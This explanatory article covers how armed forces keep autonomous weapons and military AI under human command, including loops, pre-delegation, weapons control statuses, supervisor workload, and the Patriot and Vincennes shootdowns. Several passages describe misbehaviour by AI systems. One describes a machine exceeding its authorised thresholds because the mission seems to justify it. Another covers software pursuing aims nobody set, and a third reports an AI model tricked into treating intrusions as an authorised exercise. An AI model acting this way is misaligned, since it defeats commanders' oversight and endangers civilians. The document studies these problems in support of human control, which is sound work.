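# Keeping military robots and AI under human command

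## What does it mean for a machine to be under command?

Human command of military machines means the orders, designs and procedures that armed forces use to try to make weapons that can act alone do only what commanders intend. The machines include uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, missiles that search for their own targets, guns that defend ships automatically, and software that recommends targets to an officer. Several are decades old. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems that shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. Whether such a machine is under command depends first on which parts of an attack it performs and what its commander decided beforehand.

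### One engagement, step by step

Soldiers call an attack on a target an engagement. Suppose the target is an armoured vehicle on a road behind enemy lines. A person or machine must find it, which means noticing that an object is there, and then identify it as an enemy vehicle rather than a farmer's tractor. The next step is deciding whether to attack it now, with this weapon, given who else is on the road. Firing includes releasing the weapon and guiding it to the target. Finally, someone must assess the damage and judge whether a second strike is necessary.

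Under remote control, a person performs all five steps from a distance. The operator of a remotely piloted drone spots the vehicle on the drone's video, recognises it, chooses to attack, releases the missile and looks at the wreck. Distance alone does not take any of these judgements away from the operator.

Automation gives some steps to a machine but leaves the choice of target with a person. For example, when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, sensors and processors supply everything the pilot knows about the target, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as human control, since the pilot uses that information to judge whether the specific attack is lawful and sensible.

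A weapon is autonomous when it selects its own target. Once a person switches it on, it searches, compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and attacks when the two match. The person still decides, but earlier and in more general terms, to attack whatever fits the description within a given area and time. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

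The table shows the five steps for four machines. The loitering munition in the last column is an expendable drone that circles over an area until it dives into a target.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Targeting aid | Defensive gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition hunting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Machine proposes, person checks | Machine | Machine |
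| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless a supervisor stops it | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person | Machine and supervisor | Person, by other means |

Whether a machine is under command does not depend on how sophisticated it is. The Harpy needed only to recognise a radar signal, yet it arguably meets the technical definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A targeting aid may use far more advanced image recognition and still leave every decision to attack to an officer.

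### In the loop, on the loop

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

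Most public discussion instead describes where a person stands in relation to a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The targeting aid, for example, scans images and marks and ranks likely targets, but does nothing further until someone agrees. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode works this way because a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst. The crew control the gun by setting its rules, switching it on, watching it and switching it off.

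Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with its term "operator-supervised." A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, because the machine picks the target even though the supervisor can interrupt it. American policy does not forbid such weapons, though officials sometimes suggest it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth.

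A loitering munition can fall into any of these categories. Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but human operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. By contrast, Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as autonomous, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

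The same weapon can also move from one category to another, because the categories depend on who selects the target, and a commander can often change that without changing the hardware. A defensive gun may have one mode that requires human consent to fire and another that does not. Commanders can also make the change by order, as when air-defence commanders tighten or loosen permission to fire by setting a "weapons control status". The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone runs the whole mission. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by procedure.

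Outsiders who examine the drone would have trouble telling whether it was under human command on a given day. Such doubt can last, as it has with the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts inferred that it had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes.

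A weapon may even change category without anyone changing its settings. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. Under the American definition, a particular formation is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the swarm now searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking what the commander selected or has begun to select targets itself. The software is the same in both cases, but the link between the commander's choice and what the sensor detects has weakened.

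### Command and control

That link between a commander's choice and a machine's act is a matter of command, which military doctrine separates from control, although the two words usually appear together. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Australian doctrine. Command there consists of having responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions, and leading. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, so that they carry out their orders. For a machine, then, command means setting its purpose and limits and answering for the result, while control means steering it and stopping it.

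A person can remain in command of a weapon after giving up control of it. An arrow cannot be called back once it is shot, and Horowitz and Scharre note that the same is true of most projectiles since. An officer who launches a missile that cannot turn back gives up control at launch. The officer is still in command, having picked the target and known how the missile would behave, and will have to answer for the strike.

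To show what the demand for meaningful human control must exclude, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a closed room whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, which never fires otherwise. There is a human in the loop, and in a mechanical sense that person controls the weapon completely. But the person knows nothing about the target or the circumstances, and so cannot judge whether to fire. The content of the demand is still disputed, but it is that people keep real and informed influence over each use of force, and the person pressing the button has no such influence.

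Hepworth and colleagues go further and argue that armed forces should ask for meaningful human command instead of meaningful human control. They understand control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They think it fails in war because an enemy will jam the link needed to intervene, and because constant supervision removes the speed that made the machine worth having. They base their alternative on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how.

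They illustrate it with an invented story. A commander must send a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle and orders it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the report arrives.

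This is a reasonable argument for command without constant control, at least for an ambulance. The problem arises when the vehicle goes past its threshold because the purpose of the mission seems to justify it. A sergeant who did this would be showing initiative, and an army can train him, question him afterwards and punish him if he was wrong. A machine cannot answer for its actions, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command rests does not extend to machines. The commander can at most have confidence in how the vehicle behaves. So the less control a commander keeps during a mission, the more depends on the limits set beforehand and on whether the machine may relax them. If the vehicle were armed, the same latitude could allow an attack that nobody approved.

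### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem long before autonomous drones existed. They wanted positive control, the assurance that a weapon acts when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that it never acts otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called the tension between them the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available, because an enemy who believes that a surprise attack could leave the arsenal unusable has a reason to strike first. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could start an escalation that ends in catastrophe, so it must never happen.

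Measures that strengthen either positive or negative control tend to weaken the other, and pre-delegation is the clearest example. Suppose only the president can order a nuclear strike. An enemy who destroys the capital and its communications may then prevent the use of weapons that are still intact. To avoid this, the president can give lower commanders, in advance, the authority and means to fire. An attack on the capital then no longer disables the force, which improves positive control. But negative control is weaker, because more people can now start a nuclear war, and some of them will be under attack with a confused picture of events. In an essay on nuclear command systems, Arceneaux argues that states that delegate this way early in a crisis endanger stability.

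An autonomous weapon system is a kind of pre-delegation to a machine. If a drone needs approval by radio for every attack, the enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming the radio. Permission to attack without the link removes that weakness, but the drone may then carry out attacks that its operator would have refused.

The conflict tends to arise, but it is not inevitable. American nuclear warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes of altitude, expected in its intended use. A warhead that falls off a truck will not detonate, but a proper launch produces the sequence anyway. The sensors therefore provide negative control while barely interfering with intended use. Other restrictions can weaken the control they are meant to provide. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly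 superiors restrict subordinates, even to the point where they cannot do their jobs, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find workarounds that the superiors may not know about or fully understand.

Planners also apply the word "never" less strictly to robots with conventional weapons than to nuclear forces. The Department of Defense asks for the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to be reduced to acceptable levels. It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. Someone therefore has to decide how rare unintended engagements must be.

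### Four ways for subordination to fail

A machine can escape its commander's intention in four ways, which call for different remedies.

1. The machine errs. It carries out the task it has, but a sensor misreads an object, the code contains a fault, or the battlefield presents something that no designer foresaw. An enemy decoy that fools the sensor belongs here too, since the enemy has misled the machine without taking charge of it.

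2. The human fails to supervise. A person holds the power to approve or to stop an attack and uses it badly, for want of time, information or attention. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

3. An enemy or insider takes control. The machine may work perfectly and obey every order, but the orders come from someone with no right to give them, or an intruder has altered the software before delivery. Nuclear forces guard against the theft or misuse of a weapon with code locks, which leave it inert in the hands of anyone without the code.

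4. The machine pursues something nobody ordered. Its sensors work, its supervisor is awake and no intruder has touched it, but the aim that its software in fact follows is not the aim its commander gave it.

Real accidents do not always fit these divisions. Early in the Iraq War of 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The machine made an error, but a supervised machine can act on such an error only if its supervisors allow it, so an inquiry would need to examine the supervision as well as the software.

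Military rules have so far dealt much more with error, poor supervision and hostile interference than with aims that nobody set. The causes of failure listed in the Department of Defense's directive include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The list does not include aims that nobody set, and the directive's closest provision is a requirement that testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

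Hepworth and colleagues give a harmless example of how such an aim could arise. They imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant around unless someone tells it otherwise. It does this because a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, gives extra weight to familiar data when the vehicle chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers might well think that it has grown fond of him. Better sensors would only make it follow him more accurately.

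## How is authority given to a machine before launch?

A commander who expects to lose contact with a weapon must set its limits in the order before launch. An order can combine a permitted area, a time window, a list of target types, a maximum number of attacks and conditions that end the mission. For example, an armed drone might be allowed to attack armoured vehicles up to four times in one valley between 2 and 4 p.m., with orders to fly home if it runs low on fuel or loses track of its position.

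The machine needs different information to stay within each limit. It needs a clock to keep to the time window and a counter to limit the number of attacks. To stay inside the permitted area, it needs a reliable position, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming or faking satellite signals. A limit on target type is harder to follow because it depends on how well the machine's sensors and software can tell one object from another. Some conditions that end a mission, such as low fuel, are easy to detect, but others, such as the arrival of civilians, are not.

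American policy requires some of these limits. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that fit its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. Scharre (2023) points out that the earlier version limited only time, and that "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than "ensure", the word it replaced.

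The 2023 wording may not last. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in which AI could initiate actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

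Area limits are older than autonomous drones. A kill box is a block of a map grid in which commanders have coordinated their own forces' fire in advance, so that a pilot who finds a target there can attack it quickly. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. The first joint manual, in 2005, described blue and purple kill boxes. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, the American office that writes the manual, aircraft in a blue box could attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that had set it up. A purple box integrated air attacks with other fire.

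This coordination speeds up attacks and lowers the risk of hitting friendly troops. A pilot still has to judge what is in the box, because the coordination does not make everything there a target. If an autonomous weapon flies into the same box, either its software has to make that judgement or the order has to make it unnecessary.

### Hold, tight and free

An air-defence commander's weapons control status has three settings. The first two columns below follow US Army wording reproduced on Army Study Guide, a website for soldiers. The other two columns give an interpretation of what each setting would mean for a machine.

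| Status | What it permits | What a machine must recognise | If it cannot identify an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | An attack, and a genuine order | No attack |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile | Hostile aircraft | No attack |
| Weapons free | Fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly | Friendly aircraft | Attack permitted |

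Weapons free, the loosest status, requires the least recognition by the machine. The weapon only has to identify friendly forces, which may carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal. The rule therefore allows it to fire on an airliner that does not answer. Under weapons tight, the machine must not fire on an object it cannot identify, but it can still fire on one it wrongly identifies as hostile.

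Soldiers also receive "hostile criteria", rules that define which detected targets count as hostile and under what circumstances. A human crew can work from a few sentences, but a machine needs the criteria expressed as features it can measure, such as speed, heading, shape or radar emissions. Whoever chooses those features decides much of what the weapon will attack.

In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander specifies the conditions and limits within which lower control posts may use the commander's authority, depending on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. The power to set the weapons control status may be delegated further down, to the tactical level.

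*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, argues that armed forces should govern autonomous weapons with these same statuses. It considers weapons free or tight defensible in a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, with large warships and little civilian traffic. But it says a weapon in the streets of central Tehran should be under weapons hold, with a human authorising each engagement. It also argues that a status makes someone accountable, because it is a named decision with an owner.

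The piece is right about accountability, since an inquiry can find out who set weapons free and what that officer knew. But its easy case is easy because it assumes there is little civilian traffic. If a ferry full of evacuees sails into the strait, weapons stay free until somebody changes the status. A human crew might notice that a contact was behaving like a ferry and hold fire anyway, but a machine would do so only if someone had given it a rule for ferries and a way to recognise one.

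Weapons hold also has a gap, because the standard wording permits fire in self-defence without an order. If that exception covers an uncrewed machine, the machine may fire without approval whenever its software classifies something as an attack. A commander who wants a person to approve every shot would have to remove the exception, and perhaps accept losing the machine.

### From an order to a program

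A machine can obey an order only if its software can represent that order. Even systems without autonomy can easily fail at this, as happened with kill boxes. According to Fillman and DeFore, the agency that maintains American military message formats added the code KILLBX for them in 2005. The software that produced orders for the use of airspace never adopted the new format, so its available terms stayed as they were in 2004. The Air Force decided in 2007 to replace that software, which left too little money to upgrade it, and the replacement had still not arrived by 2022.

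The 2014 and 2018 editions of the kill box manual contained instructions that units could not carry out in their digital systems, and the manual's writers did not learn this until a review in 2020. After a live test in December 2021, staff had a standard way to express a kill box in the old format, but they still had to track each box's status by hand. The resulting manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check the details.

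Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and two defence companies have tried to develop orders that both officers and robots can use. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a planner writes the order, software translates it, a logical check tests it for violations, and the robot then carries it out.

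The planner writes the mission as a chart of goals in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format. Each goal has three exits. A robot boat that has finished searching an area takes the "succeed" exit to its next goal. It takes the "fail" exit only after a failure from which it cannot recover. If its engine does not start at the first attempt, the goal is still under way. It takes the "constraint" exit when it recognises that carrying on would break an ethical rule or an order. This exit is separate from "fail" because it often leads to a different goal. A boat with a dead sonar should probably go home, whereas one that finds divers in its path might wait or consult its commander.

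Translators turn this chart into code in programming languages such as Java. They also produce an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, from which a program can draw logical conclusions. The vocabulary includes missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. One relation records that a vehicle can execute a goal, and another that it can identify a constraint, meaning it can recognise when the constraint is about to be violated.

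The check can then establish that the vehicles have the declared abilities their goals require, that at least one route through the chart could achieve the mission, and that no vehicle violates a constraint on any route. If the order requires consulting a human before using lethal force, the check should expose any route to firing that skips the consultation. Charts may contain loops, provided that time limits ensure the mission ends.

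During execution, the software divides work as a ship's crew would. The top level follows the chart of goals, as a captain would. A middle level runs scripted tasks such as a search pattern, and the lowest carries out commands like "Left rudder 30 degrees".

The proof applies to the plan and depends on certain assumptions. The largest is that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice a coming violation, which Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge assuming. They also leave the conditions that make a violation imminent outside the model, to be worked out separately. Suppose the order permits attacks only on tanks and the robot's camera system misidentifies a tractor as a tank. The robot would detect no coming violation, so it would not take the constraint exit. It would destroy the tractor while following an approved route, and the proof would still be correct.

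A confidence score does not close this gap. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt gives the example of a ground robot whose software assigns 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the object fits what the model learned. In good light and familiar conditions, that may be a fair guide to what is there, but in fog the software might classify every vehicle as a truck. An enemy might also set out cardboard wheels to fool the robot, which could still report 95 per cent.

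Even the logical part can mislead, because the ontology language treats missing information as unknown, not as false. If a rule requires every attack to have an authorising officer and the planner forgets to enter one, a reasoning program may infer that some unnamed officer exists. A commander would want an error message instead. Brutzman and colleagues report this general problem and were exploring another checking language to avoid it.

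A check before launch also does not make sure the machine follows its plan afterwards. That requires enforcement during the mission, such as a monitor that keeps the machine inside its boundaries or Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which would block a forbidden lethal action.

### Why decide early?

Devitt wants to use the time before a mission for the careful thought that the mission does not allow. Some autonomous systems, such as weapons that intercept missiles, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle that crosses an ocean at a few knots, are so slow that a person's attention lapses. A swarm may require too many decisions at once. Training can speed up a practised reaction, but Devitt argues it cannot speed up deliberate reasoning in the same way.

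Her model is the advance care directive, which patients began to write in the 1970s so that doctors would not give them unwanted treatments if they later lost the ability to decide. An advance control directive would record a commander's decisions for a period when the commander cannot intervene. It would describe the machine and the terrain and weather that suit it, authorise particular missions, and set out the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for which functions and what the machine must record.

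The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow a fast system down in simulation until people could examine each decision, and speed a slow one up until its behaviour became visible. They would derive the conditions that trigger each permitted action from these trials. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, and it would hand over its records once communication resumed. Drawing on medical consent, Devitt adds that commanders do not bear full moral responsibility if they signed on the basis of misleading or partial information.

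Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University have a different reason for moving human choice earlier. In their 2026 Breaking Defense proposal, *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that final approval comes too late. By the time an officer sees a request to strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, so the officer chooses from the remaining options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore the choice but slow operations too much.

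They would instead encode the commander's intent in the software as constraints and numerical weightings. They treat a machine's activity as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some kinds of behaviour and weakens others, as an equaliser does with sound, and the result, S(f), is what the machine does.

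The complaint about late approval is persuasive, even where a human is firmly in the loop, but the remedy is much less developed. Annett and Giordano report no test and do not show how an actual order would become a weighting. A weighting also suits preferences, such as concealment over speed, better than prohibitions. If a commander forbids attacks on hospitals, it is not enough to make the machine less inclined to attack them, so the hard constraints would have to cover that part of the order. In their model, influence also shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic, so the machine would have the most freedom when events had moved furthest from what the commander foresaw.

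### When the situation changes after approval

Medicine has the same problem with advance care directives. Devitt concedes that, despite some successes, much of the evidence does not link these directives to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every way an illness might develop. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to functions that people can plan for, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point seems right, but a machine that keeps to the agreement is little comfort when the agreement is out of date. The comparison also weakens because a patient's directive governs the patient's own body, while a commander's directive endangers other people, who did not agree to it.

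Authority given before launch can expire or shrink. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a fielded system exercises before anyone can intervene. If the machine acts by default and finishes before a supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for a result they did not decide on. Harm can also build up from small steps that each look permissible, so checking them separately may miss it. An enemy may also deceive the machine about what it is allowed to do. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers tricked an AI model into treating its intrusions into roughly thirty organisations as an authorised defensive exercise.

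He proposes that a mechanism outside the AI system should check authority at the moment of action. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. It could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but would need a person's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm. During the mission, decisions would also pass back to a human if trust in the machine's inputs dropped or a proposed action did not match its assessment of the situation.

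Authority that expires at a set time needs only a clock, so the limit works even if the machine's assessment of its surroundings is completely wrong. Authority that shrinks when conditions change depends on a signal of the change, which the machine may miss. Both methods can cause missed attacks, because jamming can block any fresh approval.

### A refugee column in the second hour

Suppose a commander sends armed drones into a 10 km by 10 km square from 14:00 to 16:00. Under a "weapons tight" order, they may attack armoured vehicles, at most four times between them. Reconnaissance just before launch shows no civilians. By 15:00 the drones have made one attack. At 15:10 several hundred refugees enter from the east on foot, on tractors and in buses, along a road that retreating enemy armour is also using. The drones have lost contact with their operators.

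The area limit does not protect the refugees, because they are inside the area. At a walking pace of 4 km an hour they need two and a half hours to cross it, so those on foot will still be there when the mission ends. The time limit will protect them from 16:00, but not during the 50 minutes before that. The cap still allows three attacks, so it limits the harm but does not prevent it.

The target list helps protect the buses if the software recognises them, but it may fail to protect a tractor pulling a metal trailer. It also fails when an enemy armoured vehicle drives among the refugees, because the drone can identify the vehicle correctly and still kill the people beside it. Weapons tight would allow the same attack, since the vehicle is hostile. Weapons free would be worse if it replaced the target list, because nobody in the column is identifiably friendly. Weapons hold, without the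 self-defence exception, would protect the refugees completely, but with the link down it would also end the attack on the armour.

The commander could have added a rule against firing when civilians are near the target. A check like the Naval Postgraduate School's could prove that every route through the mission complies with the rule, assuming the drones can recognise civilians, including those under a tarpaulin on a trailer.

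Giving authority for a shorter time would help only if the time were short enough. If permission had to be renewed every hour, an officer who saw the empty road at 15:00 would reasonably have renewed it until 16:00, and the refugees would gain nothing. If it had to be renewed every 15 minutes, it would lapse at 15:15 at the latest, five minutes after they arrived. But the drones would then need seven renewals after launch to complete two hours, and the loss of contact would end their attack well before 16:00.

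Other precautions don't require the drones to recognise refugees. If the road runs straight across the square, a no-attack strip 1 km wide on each side removes 20 of the 100 square kilometres and protects anyone who stays near the road, including enemy armour. The order could also end the mission once the drones count more than, say, twenty moving vehicles. That might save the refugee column, but it would also call off the attack if that many enemy tanks arrived.

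## Can a human supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

If the drones over the refugee column had kept their link, a supervisor could have looked at the road and stopped them from firing. How likely that is depends partly on whether the drones need approval for each attack or the supervisor can only veto attacks. Navies call it "command by negation" when a captain lets subordinates act without asking and speaks up only to overrule them.

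| | Approval before each attack | Veto during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | One proposed target, with the evidence the software has selected | Many moving objects, each with the label the software has given it |
| What the supervisor must judge | Whether this target is right | Which of the attacks needs a closer look, and whether it is wrong |
| How long it can take | Until the target escapes or the threat arrives | Until the weapon can no longer be stopped |
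| What happens if the supervisor does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead |

The last row matters most because supervisors get tired and distracted. An overloaded supervisor causes missed attacks under approval, but lets wrong attacks through under veto. Navies accept the veto for defensive guns because a ship that fails to shoot at an incoming missile may sink. The case for approval is much stronger for a drone attacking a truck, since failing to attack usually means losing only an opportunity.

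If attacks go ahead unless a supervisor vetoes them, an inquiry also cannot easily tell whether the supervisor agreed with an attack or never noticed it.

### Seconds and queues

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds. If the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km out, the last 17 seconds are too late. If the radar and software then take 10 seconds to establish what the object is doing, and an interceptor takes 6 to reach it, the supervisor has about 50 seconds left.

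In about 50 seconds, a practised person can check a few facts and say yes or no. If four missiles arrive together and one person judges them in turn, each gets about 13 seconds. If a missile flies low and the radar first detects it at 10 km, the person has about one second, which is too short for a considered approval or veto.

When attacks are less urgent but more numerous, the limit is instead how many requests a supervisor can review. Suppose twenty drones each send one request for approval every ten minutes, and each review takes 45 seconds. Two requests arrive per minute and take 90 seconds to review, which would occupy 1.5 supervisors full time. A lone supervisor receives 120 requests an hour and can review only 80. After an hour, 40 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour. The queue keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at this rate.

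The supervisor can keep up only by cutting each review to 30 seconds or less. Switching to a veto removes the queue because the drones no longer wait for approval, but the supervisor can still examine only 80 of the 120 attacks, so one in three goes ahead unreviewed.

Two supervisors with ten drones each would be busy 75 per cent of the time, but requests would still bunch together. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is roughly ρS ÷ 2(1 − ρ), where S is the review time and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The wait is about 70 seconds with ten drones per supervisor and nearly 15 minutes with thirteen, which one supervisor could in theory just handle. If a commander staffs for the average workload, supervisors will therefore be overwhelmed whenever several drones find targets at once.

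### Two aircraft and eleven engagements

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what happens when operators have very little time. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and show operators the results as icons on a screen.

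Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft carried an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded signal. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

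The battery was also working without outside help because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, and its operators were newly trained, according to another FlightGlobal report. British investigators called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it chose its targets without people. The operators had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how soldiers and the system worked together. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

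On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The centre ordered a launch, and Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official summary did not explain the misidentification. Two batteries of the same type can share a weakness, so the second report was probably weaker confirmation of the first than it may have seemed to the command centre.

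In both cases, the machine mislabeled a friendly aircraft and the crew accepted the label. American investigators nonetheless found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took no disciplinary action after the F/A-18 inquiry, which took more than 20 months to appear.

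Much of the blame lies outside the control van. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause explained the loss of the Tornado. The board's list of contributory factors, which Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* reproduces, includes five that the operators on duty that night had not chosen: the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the routing of aircraft.

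Hawley found that operational tests had shown years earlier that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training didn't cover this. They practised set routines in a culture that encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system without question, so in his account they did what the Army had taught them to do.

That trust made more sense for the war Patriot's designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board noted that a largely automatic system suits heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. American Patriot units mistakenly shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles, those two mistakes still made up 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements. A crew that knew these proportions would have had good reason to doubt an alarm,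 even from software that was almost always right about friendly aircraft.

### The airliner that was climbing

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had more time and better data than the Patriot crews, and still shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony.

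The recordings of Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed an aircraft that climbed steadily and sent only a Mode III transponder code, the kind civilian aircraft use. The crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The mistake began with a transponder reading. The officer in charge of identification had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airfield. The device that read transponders did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it stayed set to the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It then picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground.

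Once the word "F-14" had spread through the control room, the crew interpreted later information to fit it. A petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The officer responsible for air defence passed this on to the captain without looking at the console in front of him. The large display the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

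Captain Will Rogers practised command by negation, leaving the air picture largely to his air-defence officer while he dealt with the gunboats. But firing at the aircraft required his decision, so there was a human in the loop. The ship had sent repeated radio warnings and received no answer, probably because the airliner's pilot was not listening on the emergency frequency. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and gave the order to fire at about 10. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that two missiles hit the aircraft and 290 people died.

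The failure was mostly human. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The equipment contributed because a transponder device stayed pointed at the airfield and the main display did not show altitude. Aegis also could not identify the type of aircraft it tracked, a task its designers had left to people.

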